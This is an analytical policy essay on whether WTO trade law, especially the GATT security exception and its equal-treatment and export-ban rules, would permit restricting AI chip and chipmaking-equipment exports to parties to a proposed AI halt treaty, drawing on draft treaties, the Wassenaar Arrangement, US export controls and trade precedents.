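# WTO Security Exceptions and Making Chip Exports Conditional on Joining an AI Halt Treaty

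## The halt treaty proposal and the trade rules it meets

A halt treaty is a proposed international agreement whose parties would stop work towards artificial superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks) and would let others verify that they had stopped. Some versions include a membership condition, under which parties may export AI chips, and the machines that make them, only to other parties. The main suppliers of these goods all belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid members to ban exports or to favour some members' trade over others'. Those rules have exceptions, including one for security, and the question is whether the membership condition qualifies for any of them.

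The question is hypothetical for now, since no halt treaty is in force and no WTO tribunal has ruled on a condition of this kind. A halt does have public support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly backs it. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), 64% of Americans in the institute's polling opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

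Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI designed a second agreement for "middle powers", states that can neither win an AI race nor stop the superpowers from running one.

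### Why the proposals restrict chips

Chips are easier to count than software, which anyone can copy, or researchers, who can change countries. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which also argues for a halt, rests on the observation that the only known way to make powerful general AI is to run enormous computations on neural networks. Those computations need thousands of specialised, expensive chips.

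Scher and colleagues measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. They calculate that sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. The MIRI draft would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times that much. A state with a few dozen chips therefore could not train a frontier model in any useful time.

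These chips also depend on very few firms. NVIDIA designs most of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their circuits. The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need. In an essay on states that stay outside the treaty, MIRI argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, no outside country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI hardware, and outsiders' existing chips would wear out and become obsolete. The argument is weaker if China stays out, because China has a domestic supply chain that makes some notable AI chips.

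Better algorithms also weaken the chip restriction by reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls threefold each year, which would bring it below half a percent of its original level in five years. They propose restricting research as well as chips, but a state outside the treaty would have no duty to obey the research ban. MIRI replies that a state short of chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's advantage.

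### MIRI's draft

The draft imagines a coalition that the United States and China lead. Its chip clause is Article VI, under which no party may sell AI chips or the equipment for making them unless the treaty's technical agency authorises and tracks the sale. How the agency should decide depends on the goods and on the buyer:

| Goods | Buyer in a party | Buyer in a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
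| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption; the Executive Council must agree by consensus | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for them | No restriction | Only with authorisation and tracking |

"Advanced" here means any chip made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, which includes smartphone processors, so the last row covers much more than AI chips. The agency could still approve a particular sale under a presumption of denial, so the clause is not quite a ban. Scher and colleagues, though, describe it in their commentary as allowing sales to parties "but not to non-Party states".

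The proposal's main reason for limiting chip exports to treaty parties is monitoring. A party must place every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility and let inspectors check what the chips are doing. Nobody could make the same check in a state that had not signed. Chipmaking equipment gets stricter treatment because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a chip factory keeps producing for many. A state might join, build up a chip industry with imported machines and then withdraw. Before approving equipment exports, even to a party, the Executive Council (at first just the United States and China) would assess the risk of that buyer diverting the machines or leaving the treaty.

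Scher and colleagues also want the rule to attract states to the treaty, and they call the ability to make and own chips without provoking a response from other states "a positive incentive to join". MIRI's essay on non-parties more bluntly describes carrots and sticks. Members would share the coalition's computing clusters, while outsiders would lose access to chips and face import bans on their AI services.

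In a trade dispute, these two reasons would not carry equal weight. A government that withholds chips because nobody can inspect them can point to a protective purpose. But a complainant would quote the passages about incentives and argue that the refusal is pressure to sign a treaty. It could add that the draft lets people inside the coalition keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, but sets no such minimum for buyers outside it, who would face a presumption of denial on even a single chip. A fair answer is that parties, unlike non-parties, undertake to watch for small purchases that add up to a large cluster.

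Neither the chip clause nor the commentary on it mentions the WTO or its agreements. The precedents that Scher and colleagues offer come from arms control and export control: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Western embargo on the Communist bloc during the Cold War, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the recent American controls on AI chips. These show that governments have long withheld dangerous goods from outsiders, but not that a trade tribunal would approve. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, admits that its drafters were "not well-versed in international law". Its first article does give a reason for excluding non-parties, which is "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth".

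### The middle-power draft

MIRI's plan needs both superpowers at the start, while the middle-power draft is meant to work without them. Its agreement would take effect once the signatories accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Its designers think this threshold is high enough to put pressure on a superpower and low enough to reach without one.

Members would place comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. They would impose further penalties on any non-member that pursued dangerous AI research. Members would set red lines in advance and attach a countermeasure to each, escalating from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. They would act together so that no single member bore all the retaliation. At the extreme, members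 could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

The designers argue that a state which automates AI research could gain an ever-growing lead, after which no rival could restrain it. A coalition therefore has to act early, while economic pressure can still change a government's mind. They expect the coalition's growth to attract further members, since each new member makes staying out less attractive. They concede that these measures depart significantly from established custom, and they defend the trade restrictions by citing two arms control precedents, the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

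The draft contains two kinds of trade measure. The basic export controls apply to every state outside the treaty, regardless of its conduct. The escalating penalties depend on conduct, so a state that doesn't pursue frontier AI would never face them. MIRI's draft has a similar split, because its Article XII provides for trade restrictions and sanctions where there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Penalties for conduct should be easier to present as a response to a threat than controls on every outsider. But the most severe penalty, full economic isolation, is also far broader than the basic controls, because it would stop trade in goods unrelated to computing.

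Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the proposal "admirably honest" about what such a coalition would have to do, but sees no way the US government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. MIRI does not expect a sudden agreement. Its *Summary* of its draft, from May 2026, describes a gradual path that begins with joint commitments and limited information sharing between the United States and China.

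### The test case

Suppose a halt treaty has entered into force and five suppliers have joined: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Together they design most AI chips, fabricate the processors, produce the memory and build the most important manufacturing equipment. They refuse to export AI chips or chipmaking equipment to any non-party. This ban is stricter than MIRI's presumption of denial, and it makes clear what a tribunal would have to judge.

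Two WTO members outside the treaty want to buy chips. Country A needs them for civilian data centres, has no frontier AI programme and is on good terms with all five suppliers. Country B is a rival of the suppliers and is building frontier AI. The membership condition applies equally to both, but their legal positions may be very different, because a security claim may be less convincing against Country A than against Country B.

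Taiwan is on the list even though Scher and colleagues do not expect it to sign. They suggest that it declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it already does under the NPT through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the test case, that counts as joining. But the coalition would then be supplying a government because of its safeguards, even though it had not signed, and Country A could reasonably ask for the same terms.

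### The World Trade Organization

The WTO began work in 1995 as the successor to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a post-war agreement that had coordinated trade policy without a permanent organisation. An updated GATT remains the WTO's main agreement on trade in goods. The WTO has 166 members, which account for 98% of global trade (Valencia, 2024). Members need not be states. Hong Kong is a member, according to Full Fact's *An introduction to the World Trade Organisation*, and Taiwan belongs as a separate customs territory. The European Union and its member states are all members, so a complaint about Dutch lithography machines might name the Netherlands, the Union or both.

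Two GATT duties matter most here. Under the most-favoured-nation rule in Article I, a member that gives a trade advantage to any country must give it to every WTO member. Article XI generally forbids quantitative restrictions, which are bans, quotas and discretionary licences on imports or exports. Article XX provides general exceptions to these duties for listed aims such as protecting life or conserving resources, and Article XXI provides a security exception.

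The WTO has no prosecutor. By its own account, its members enforce the rules themselves, under procedures they negotiated. A member with a grievance first requests consultations. If talks fail, it can ask for a panel of three people to hear the case and issue a report. In the first case where a panel interpreted Article XXI, Ukraine requested consultations with Russia in September 2016 over limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russian territory. The two sides met without success that November, and the panel reported in April 2019 (extracts in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*). If Country A waited that long, the chips it had wanted to buy might be close to obsolete when the ruling came. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019.

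The suppliers also could not easily rewrite the rules to suit a halt treaty, because WTO members normally decide by consensus. In *How does the WTO's consensus-based decision-making process work*, the Hinrich Foundation defines consensus as the absence of any formal objection. Country A and Country B would each have a chance to object.

### The security exception

Article XXI opens by providing that nothing in the GATT shall be read as doing certain things. Three paragraphs follow:

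- **Paragraph (a)** lets a member withhold information if disclosure would harm its essential security interests.
- **Paragraph (b)** lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, and then lists three situations. The action may (i) relate to fissionable materials, the stuff of nuclear fuel and bombs. It may (ii) relate to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods "for the purpose of supplying a military establishment", directly or indirectly. Or the member may (iii) take it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".
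- **Paragraph (c)** lets a member carry out its obligations under the United Nations Charter for keeping international peace and security.

The suppliers would invoke paragraph (b) first. The words "which it considers" give the member at least some freedom to judge for itself, and the central dispute about the article is how much. Of the three situations, the first does not apply to silicon chips. The second might cover sales to Country B if its armed forces would use the chips. The third would require the suppliers to treat the danger of superintelligence, or their relations with the buyer, as an emergency.

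The WTO's agreements on services and intellectual property contain almost the same exception. The services version would matter if the coalition went beyond the test case and restricted remote access to chips. MIRI's draft would still let a company in Country A rent monitored chips in a party's data centre over the internet, but Scher and colleagues mention cutting off that access as a possible next step. Such a ban would fall under the services agreement, whose exception also requires members to inform the WTO's Council for Trade in Services of security measures taken under the equivalents of paragraphs (b) and (c).

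Existing export controls mostly depend on who the buyer is and what the goods are for. An analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the US terms for selling some advanced chips to China: case-by-case approval, a cap at half the volume sold to American customers, and checks on buyers to prevent military use. Country A would do well under such a test because its data centres are civilian and it has good relations with the suppliers. Under the membership condition, an official could reject its application without reviewing it if Country A had not joined the treaty.

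The suppliers would answer that membership matters because a friendly buyer can resell its chips, rent them to a foreign laboratory or change its government, and only the treaty's inspections would reveal it. This is a serious argument for wanting inspections everywhere, but it does not fit easily into Article XXI. The situations listed under paragraph (b) concern the nature of the goods, their military use or the state of international relations. Only paragraph (c) refers to obligations under another treaty, the UN Charter. Country A's decision not to sign is not in itself a ground that the article recognises, so the suppliers would have to connect their refusal to supply Country A to a military use or an emergency.

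## The Wassenaar Arrangement and how chip exports are controlled now

Governments already restrict exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, so a halt treaty would tighten existing controls rather than interrupt free trade. The most relevant international body is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their restrictions on conventional weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). If the Arrangement adopted the membership condition, the five suppliers in the test case could tell a panel that they were following a shared international standard, but the Arrangement's own rules make adoption very unlikely. Chip controls outside the Arrangement use other tests, such as where a customer has its headquarters or how likely it is to pass chips on, and none depends on whether the buyer's government has signed a treaty.

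### How the Arrangement works

Western governments set up a committee known as CoCom in 1949 to coordinate their Cold War embargo, one of MIRI's precedents. CoCom's members agreed in 1992 to open participation to Central European and former Soviet states, according to *Multilateral export controls*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank. Wassenaar replaced CoCom in 1996, and its members include Russia, the successor to the adversary that CoCom was meant to keep goods from.

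States in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on two lists of goods, one of munitions and one of dual-use items, and each state controls the listed goods under its own law. A Dutch company, for example, needs a licence from the Dutch government to export a listed machine. The arrangement's founding document, *Initial Elements* (1996), makes every approval or refusal "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". One government's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. If a second government licenses an essentially identical sale within three years of the refusal, it must tell the other participants, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. The document sets no penalty for the sale. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes the guidelines and lists of Wassenaar and similar groups as politically but not legally binding.

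Two promises in the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document are relevant to a halt treaty: the Arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", and it "will not impede bona fide civil transactions". Country A's data centres are civilian, so a blanket refusal to supply them is hard to reconcile with the second promise. The first is more open to argument, because the coalition could say that it has not singled out any group when non-parties can join by signing. But the membership condition would still restrict which states may buy, whereas Wassenaar's lists describe goods.

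The document is more useful against Country B, because participants also intend to cooperate in keeping sensitive items from military users when a state's behaviour becomes "a cause for serious concern". A rival's frontier AI programme might qualify if it had military uses and the participants shared the concern. Country A's decision to stay out of a treaty would not qualify, because the clause covers military end-uses and Country A has none.

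The Arrangement treats non-participants differently in one respect. Participants report to each other the licences they refuse for exports to non-participants, and for more sensitive goods they also report the licences they grant. Buyers outside the Arrangement can therefore still buy, but they get closer scrutiny.

### Who belongs

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists all 42 participants. Membership cuts across the chip trade:

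| | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers in the test case | United States, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Taiwan |
| Other states with a part in the chip trade | United Kingdom, Germany, France, India, Mexico | China, Singapore, Malaysia, Israel, United Arab Emirates |
| Others relevant here | Russia | Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil |

The Wassenaar Arrangement includes Russia, which Western suppliers regard as an adversary, but not Taiwan, which fabricates most of the world's advanced processors. Nobody has proposed reserving chips for Wassenaar participants, a rule that would favour Russia over Taiwan, Singapore and Israel.

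China applied to join in the 2000s. In a June 2026 background paper for SIPRI, Bromley and Maletta say the application stalled because members remained worried about China's record on proliferation, and China then lost interest. A diplomat quoted in The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) expected that members including Russia, the United States, South Korea and Japan could disagree over a Chinese application. China has also campaigned for a different system. In 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution criticising "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes, with 88 votes in favour, including those of Russia and South Africa, both Wassenaar participants. The Elcano Royal Institute considers the complaints against the existing groups unfair, but a membership condition would make such complaints much stronger, because Country A really would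 be a peaceful buyer facing a refusal.

### The limits of consensus

Every participant must agree to a decision, so each has a veto. Russia has used its veto to keep new items off the control lists. Bromley and Maletta report that several major proposals have failed since 2022. Participants still used the meetings to discuss controls on semiconductors, quantum computers and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and states then adopted those controls nationally and through the European Union. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from its yearbook, likewise attributes the growing number of national controls to the Russian veto.

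Participants reached consensus only on modest changes at the December 2025 plenary. They revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. The chair's statement does not mention chips.

American support has weakened too. In March 2025, according to Bromley and Maletta, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and "significantly curtailed" staff contact with foreign governments. Earlier, officials had looked for ways to avoid the veto. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) describes talks about a "Wassenaar minus one", in which the other members would either exclude Russia or continue without it. The Elcano paper argues instead for a separate coordination mechanism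 for like-minded suppliers, alongside the existing groups. Bromley and Maletta write that proposals for alternatives have made little progress.

A membership condition would be even harder to adopt, because all 42 states would have to consent, including any that had not joined the halt treaty and would be voting to cut off their own chip supply. The coalition would also need consensus to revise the promise about civil transactions and the rule that each state decides its own licences. A "Wassenaar minus one" would remove Russia's veto but leave those of India, Mexico, Türkiye and every other participant.

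Even after adoption, suppliers would still need paragraph (b) of the security exception, or one of the other defences, to justify refusing a sale. The Arrangement creates no legal duty to refuse, so a supplier could not tell a WTO panel that it had conflicting obligations. Paragraph (c) covers duties under the UN Charter, which do not include Wassenaar guidelines.

### What a control list could prove

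A shared list could still give the suppliers factual support. If Wassenaar had listed a class of AI chip, the suppliers could show that 42 governments, several of them rivals, had agreed that the chip was sensitive enough to license. That would make it harder for Country A to dismiss the security concern as a cover for protecting industry. The lists also have influence beyond the participants. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), speaking as head of the Arrangement's secretariat, called them "a global standard" that any country may use, and the European Union bases its common controls on them.

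This evidence is limited because it concerns the chip and not the buyer. A participant that controls a listed item still reviews each licence application and may approve it, as governments routinely do for civilian customers. Country A could accept that AI chips need a licence and ask why it cannot have one. It could also quote the promise about civil transactions, which appears in a description of the Arrangement that the WTO publishes. According to the same description, national implementation keeps export controls consistent with states' other commitments, and Country A would argue that those include the GATT.

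The suppliers might have no shared list to cite for the newest chips. Bromley and Maletta note that American restrictions on advanced semiconductors under President Biden often went beyond the lists agreed in Wassenaar and similar export control groups. A complainant could argue that a chip's absence from those lists suggests other countries did not share the concern. The suppliers could reasonably answer that one state's veto is little evidence of what the other 41 believe, and that many of them adopted the blocked controls anyway. But this would show agreement among friendly governments, which a panel would give less weight than agreement that includes a rival.

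Reports of refused licences are the most specific information that participants in the Arrangement exchange. These reports might show that several governments independently distrusted buyers in Country B, but they would be difficult to use because participants must treat them as confidential diplomatic communications.

### How the United States licenses chips

In practice, chip controls are national. The most important are those of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports and has expanded the controls in stages since October 2022. China has challenged them at the WTO. The central rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*,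 counts more than twenty embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rule applies wherever the company operates, so supplying a Chinese firm's data centre in Europe also requires a licence.

Even for China, whether the United States refuses an export depends on the chip. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported in early December that Washington still allowed NVIDIA's H200 processors into China case by case. Under the membership condition, a friendly Country A could buy none of these chips. If the United States had recently licensed them to its main rival, Country A would ask why its own civilian data centres were more dangerous than China's. The suppliers could answer that the treaty was a change of policy, made after governments recognised a new danger, but they would need to show that they had also stopped the earlier sales.

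The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the closest the United States has come to sorting the whole world into classes of buyer. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and placed countries in tiers. Broadly, close allies would have faced few limits, most other countries caps on quantity, and arms-embargoed countries refusal. The rule also covered some AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) reports protests from industry and from American partners and allies. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally rescinded it in November 2026.

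The tiers resembled a membership condition in that a civilian buyer's treatment depended heavily on its country. But the United States assigned the tiers, and a country could not move up by signing an arms control treaty. Most countries in the middle tier could still buy chips within their caps, while Country A in the test case can buy none. Allies protested even this milder scheme, which suggests that a total ban might draw stronger protests.

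### The rule of November 2026

The measure that ended the AI Diffusion Rule also introduced new controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order. Its term "SI semiconductors" therefore means ordinary AI chips and does not refer to the superintelligence that a halt treaty would forbid.

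The first new control closes a gap in the rules on cloud computing. The law firm Wiley explains, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), that since 2009 the Bureau had not treated providing cloud computing as an export, so a Chinese company that could not import restricted chips could rent time on them in a third country. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre supplying significant computing power to companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, far above the 16 at which MIRI's draft requires monitoring. Officials review applications case by case, and systems that recommend products or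 social media posts are exempt.

This control addresses one of the coalition's main worries about Country A, that it might rent its chips to a foreign laboratory. The control depends on who uses the computing power, so Country A could keep buying chips as long as its data centres did not serve restricted customers above the threshold. The Bureau also gives military reasons for it, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, which fit the security exception more easily than a refusal to sign a treaty does. A halt coalition would also want a limit on what Country A's own companies do with the chips, which the rule does not include.

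The second new control requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents need no licence in these five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. In a dispute, Country A could argue from this exemption that suppliers can manage the risk of diversion by choosing a trusted operator, and so have an alternative to refusing a whole country.

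Joining a US-led group did not guarantee Singapore access to chips. In December 2025 it helped launch the Pax Silica Declaration, a US-led initiative to secure the AI and chip supply chain, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel*. Less than a year later, Singapore's buyers needed licences because of the risk that chips would be diverted.

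The Bureau also threatens "countries that tolerate evasion" with consequences including import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system, as well as measures against the foreign companies and individuals involved. This is the part of the rule closest to the membership condition, because it makes a country's access depend on its government's behaviour. A halt coalition could argue that a state which refuses inspections is tolerating evasion in advance. But the American threat applies only when a country tolerates actual evasion, so Country A could avoid it by policing its own companies, without accepting foreign inspectors or giving up frontier AI research.

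### Bringing other suppliers into line

Two further measures put pressure on suppliers rather than buyers. The first is the US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade of February 2026, which has provisions on the "alignment" of export controls. Yee (2026) asks what alignment requires in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART's Export Control Puzzle*. Taiwan's controls matter because TSMC-made chips had reached the Chinese company Huawei, and the United States tightened its rules for chip manufacturers in response. Under the agreement and a related memorandum, the United States cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, Taiwan agreed to lower its own trade barriers, and Taiwanese companies pledged at least $250 billion of investment. The provisions make a supplier's export controls part of a trade deal, but they do not require Taiwan's customers to join any agreement.

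The second is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026. It aims at chipmaking equipment for China and other named "countries of concern", which include Russia, Iran and North Korea. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would work in four steps:

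1. American agencies would identify the equipment that China and the other countries could not obtain elsewhere, and the factories there that make advanced chips.
2. American diplomats would ask allied suppliers to ban exports of the equipment to those countries and to adopt a presumption of denial for the factories.
3. If an ally had not done so within 240 days, with one possible extension of 60, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's exports. It could reach foreign machines containing any controlled American content at all.
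4. The United States could lift those controls once the ally matched them, and would reimpose them if the ally later weakened its own.

Faisal reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill, which would give allies 150 days to comply, to the annual defence bill. On 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported a senator's view that the proposal was too broad and might have to wait. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to oppose it, arguing that the Netherlands should decide what Dutch companies export to China. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue.

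The MATCH Act is quite close in form to a membership condition, because a government escapes a restriction by adopting the required policy and comes under it again if it abandons that policy. But the required policy is an export control, and the Act puts pressure on the Dutch and Japanese governments. Buyers in Country A would lose nothing unless Congress or the executive branch named it a country of concern.

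The Dutch resistance also shows that the test case assumes a lot by supposing that all five suppliers have joined and agree. If the Netherlands objects to American pressure over sales to China, it may be even slower to give up sales to a friendly civilian buyer. The United States could use similar pressure to hold a halt coalition together, but the Dutch government might then struggle to argue before a panel that it considered refusing the sale necessary for its own security.

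The defence package includes an option that would suit Country A better. Under the Chip Security Act, as Faisal describes it, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips after export. NVIDIA has separately announced that some foreign cloud companies must install software that can track its processors for American government audits. Country A could offer to accept both. The coalition would reply that a chip's location does not reveal whether it is training a forbidden model, so tracking would have to come with some check on what the chips compute. The coalition might secure that check by contract with each data centre, but Country A could then ask why it also had to sign the treaty.

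### Controls as bargaining chips

Bromley and Maletta argue that export controls have traditionally applied to all recipients and served shared aims such as non-proliferation, whereas sanctions single out a state or buyer to change its behaviour. The membership condition resembles an export control because it applies to every non-party, but it also resembles a sanction because a state can escape it by changing its policy. Supply conditions in nuclear and chemical treaties have some of the same mix.

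Their main complaint is that governments have mixed security controls with trade bargaining. They say that the Trump administration has used export controls as leverage in trade negotiations with China, and that China has retaliated with its own controls on critical minerals. In their view, this erodes trust between governments and makes export controls less credible as security measures.

Offering to relax a chip control in return for lower tariffs could damage a government's defence under Article XXI(b). A complainant will ask how the government could have considered the control necessary for its essential security. The offer doesn't prove that it didn't, because a government can honestly believe that a sale is dangerous and still accept the danger for a large enough benefit. But a series of such bargains would make it harder to present the next export refusal as a security measure.

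A halt coalition would have a better case than that if it kept to its terms. Arms control has always involved bargaining, and what matters is whether a government's demand reduces the danger it cites. Data centre inspections do this by showing what the chips are computing, whereas a tariff cut does not. The coalition could therefore admit that it was using chips to obtain signatures and still argue that each signature made the chips safer to sell. But if it supplied one uninspected non-party in exchange for a trade concession, Country A could use that sale as its best evidence against the coalition.

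## Which trade obligations a membership condition would breach

A WTO panel hearing Country A's complaint would normally ask first whether the refusal to export breaches an obligation, and then whether an exception excuses the breach. The suppliers' reasons for refusing matter almost entirely at the second step. Country B, the rival building frontier AI, could therefore bring the same claims of breach as Country A, and they would be just as strong.

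The membership condition very probably breaches all three of the most relevant GATT articles: Article I on equal treatment, Article XI on export bans and Article XIII on discriminatory restrictions. Country A's safest claim is under Article XI.

### Equal treatment under Article I

Article I covers tariffs and also "all rules and formalities in connection with importation and exportation". Under the full text, in the WTO's *General Most-Favoured-Nation Treatment*, a member that gives any advantage to a product "originating in or destined for" another country must extend it "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product of every WTO member. The words "destined for" make this rule relevant to chip exports. The advantage is permission to export, and an H100 going to Country A is the same product as one going to a treaty party.

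The harder word is "unconditionally", because the coalition would say that Country A can have the same advantage as soon as it signs. The classic case is Belgian Family Allowances. Belgium funded family allowances by charging employers, and it imposed a levy on foreign goods to offset that cost, according to a Danish memorandum, GATT's *Belgian Tax (Allocation Familiale)* (1951). The levy, 7.5% by 1952, applied to foreign goods that Belgian public bodies bought. Goods were exempt if they came from a country with a similar scheme, in which employers paid at least 80% of the Belgian contribution and covered all their staff. Belgium exempted Luxembourg, the Netherlands, France, Italy, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It did not exempt Denmark or Norway, and both complained.

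In GATT's *Report on Belgian Family Allowances* (1952), the panel reasoned that Article I would oblige Belgium to extend its levy exemption to every GATT member, and that the content of a country's family allowance law was "irrelevant". The panel found discrimination even though the exemption was open to all countries on the same terms. The membership condition works in much the same way, because whether a company in Country A may buy a chip depends on its government's policy, and any government can qualify by changing that policy.

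The precedent is imperfect because Belgium's levy was an internal charge on imported goods, not a rule about exports. The panel also thought it would be difficult to reach "a very definite ruling" on the legal issues, although it concluded that the Belgian law was inconsistent with Article I.

Later tribunals disagreed about how broadly the principle applies. In Indonesia – Autos (1998), a panel held that a government may not make an advantage depend on anything unrelated to the product itself. In Canada – Autos (2000), another panel thought this too strict and asked instead whether the condition discriminated between products by origin. The Appellate Body reasoned similarly in EC – Seal Products (2014), allowing conditions that do not harm the competitive opportunities of any member's products. Many older trade treaties gave most-favoured-nation treatment only to countries that made a concession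 in return. The drafters of the GATT may have chosen "unconditionally" mainly to rule that out, which would also support a narrower meaning.

The membership condition fails on any of these readings. It depends on a government's signature rather than on any property of the chip. It also treats buyers differently by country, since no company in Country A can qualify, whatever it does. Finally, the suppliers want the signature as a concession in return for chips, as MIRI acknowledges when it describes access as an incentive to join.

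The disagreement would matter more if the coalition redesigned its rule so that suppliers sold chips to any data centre that accepted inspections, whether or not its government had joined the treaty. The reasoning in Indonesia – Autos would still count against the rule, because an inspection concerns the buyer and not the chip. Under the later cases, the rule would have a good chance of being upheld as long as data centres in Country A could comply. They could not if the treaty's inspectors worked only in countries that had joined.

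Country A's main difficulty under Article I is the lack of precedent. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, found no dispute in which a tribunal reached the merits of an Article I claim against security-based export controls.

### Export bans and licences under Article XI

Article XI forbids members to prohibit or restrict exports to another member by any means except duties, taxes and other charges, regardless of how they treat other buyers. It expressly covers restrictions "made effective through quotas, import or export licences or other measures". The ban in the test case is plainly a prohibition. MIRI's draft relies on authorisation with a presumption of denial, which raises the further question of when a licence counts as a restriction.

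The closest precedent is Japan – Trade in Semi-Conductors (1988), which also arose from an agreement between governments about chip exports to other countries. In 1986 Japan promised the United States that it would stop Japanese companies from selling chips below cost in third countries. Its trade ministry asked producers to comply, collected data on their costs and prices, and held up export licences while it checked them. The European Economic Community complained, and several chip-importing countries supported it. Singapore told the panel that the price of some memory chips had risen from $1.80 to $2.70 and that deliveries that had taken four to six weeks could take three months.

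The GATT panel called the wording of Article XI "comprehensive" and held that a measure can be a restriction whatever its legal status. It rejected Japan's argument that its requests were not legally binding and that companies were limiting exports in their own interest. A non-binding request counts as a restriction if companies have enough incentive to follow it and if the restriction depends essentially on government action. A halt coalition therefore could not avoid Article XI by merely asking NVIDIA and ASML to turn away customers in non-parties.

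The panel dealt with the licences separately. In an earlier case, governments had accepted that an import licence issued on the fifth working day after an application was automatic, and so was not a restriction. The panel saw no reason to treat export licences differently. It found that Japan's delays of up to three months made its licensing non-automatic and breached Article XI, although Japan said it had never refused a licence because of price. A presumption of denial is certainly a restriction too, since it limits exports more than a three-month wait does. Japan changed its system after the ruling, and Raghavan (1989), in *Japan Modifies Microchip Export Monitoring*, reported that it would collect price information only after the chips had left.

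Later panels applied the same principle to official discretion. As Jaffe recounts, the panel in India – Quantitative Restrictions (1999) held that discretionary import licensing is inherently restrictive because officials may refuse. The Appellate Body reached a similar result in January 2015 in a case about Argentina's import approvals. According to METI, Japan's trade ministry, the problem was that importers needed approval under unclear standards.

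In China – Raw Materials, whose reports WTO members adopted in 2012, the panel accepted that a government may use licences to administer a restriction permitted by another WTO provision, including the security exception, as long as the licensing adds no restriction of its own. China's system failed this test because officials could demand an unspecified number of "other" documents from an applicant, which left them free to reject almost anyone.

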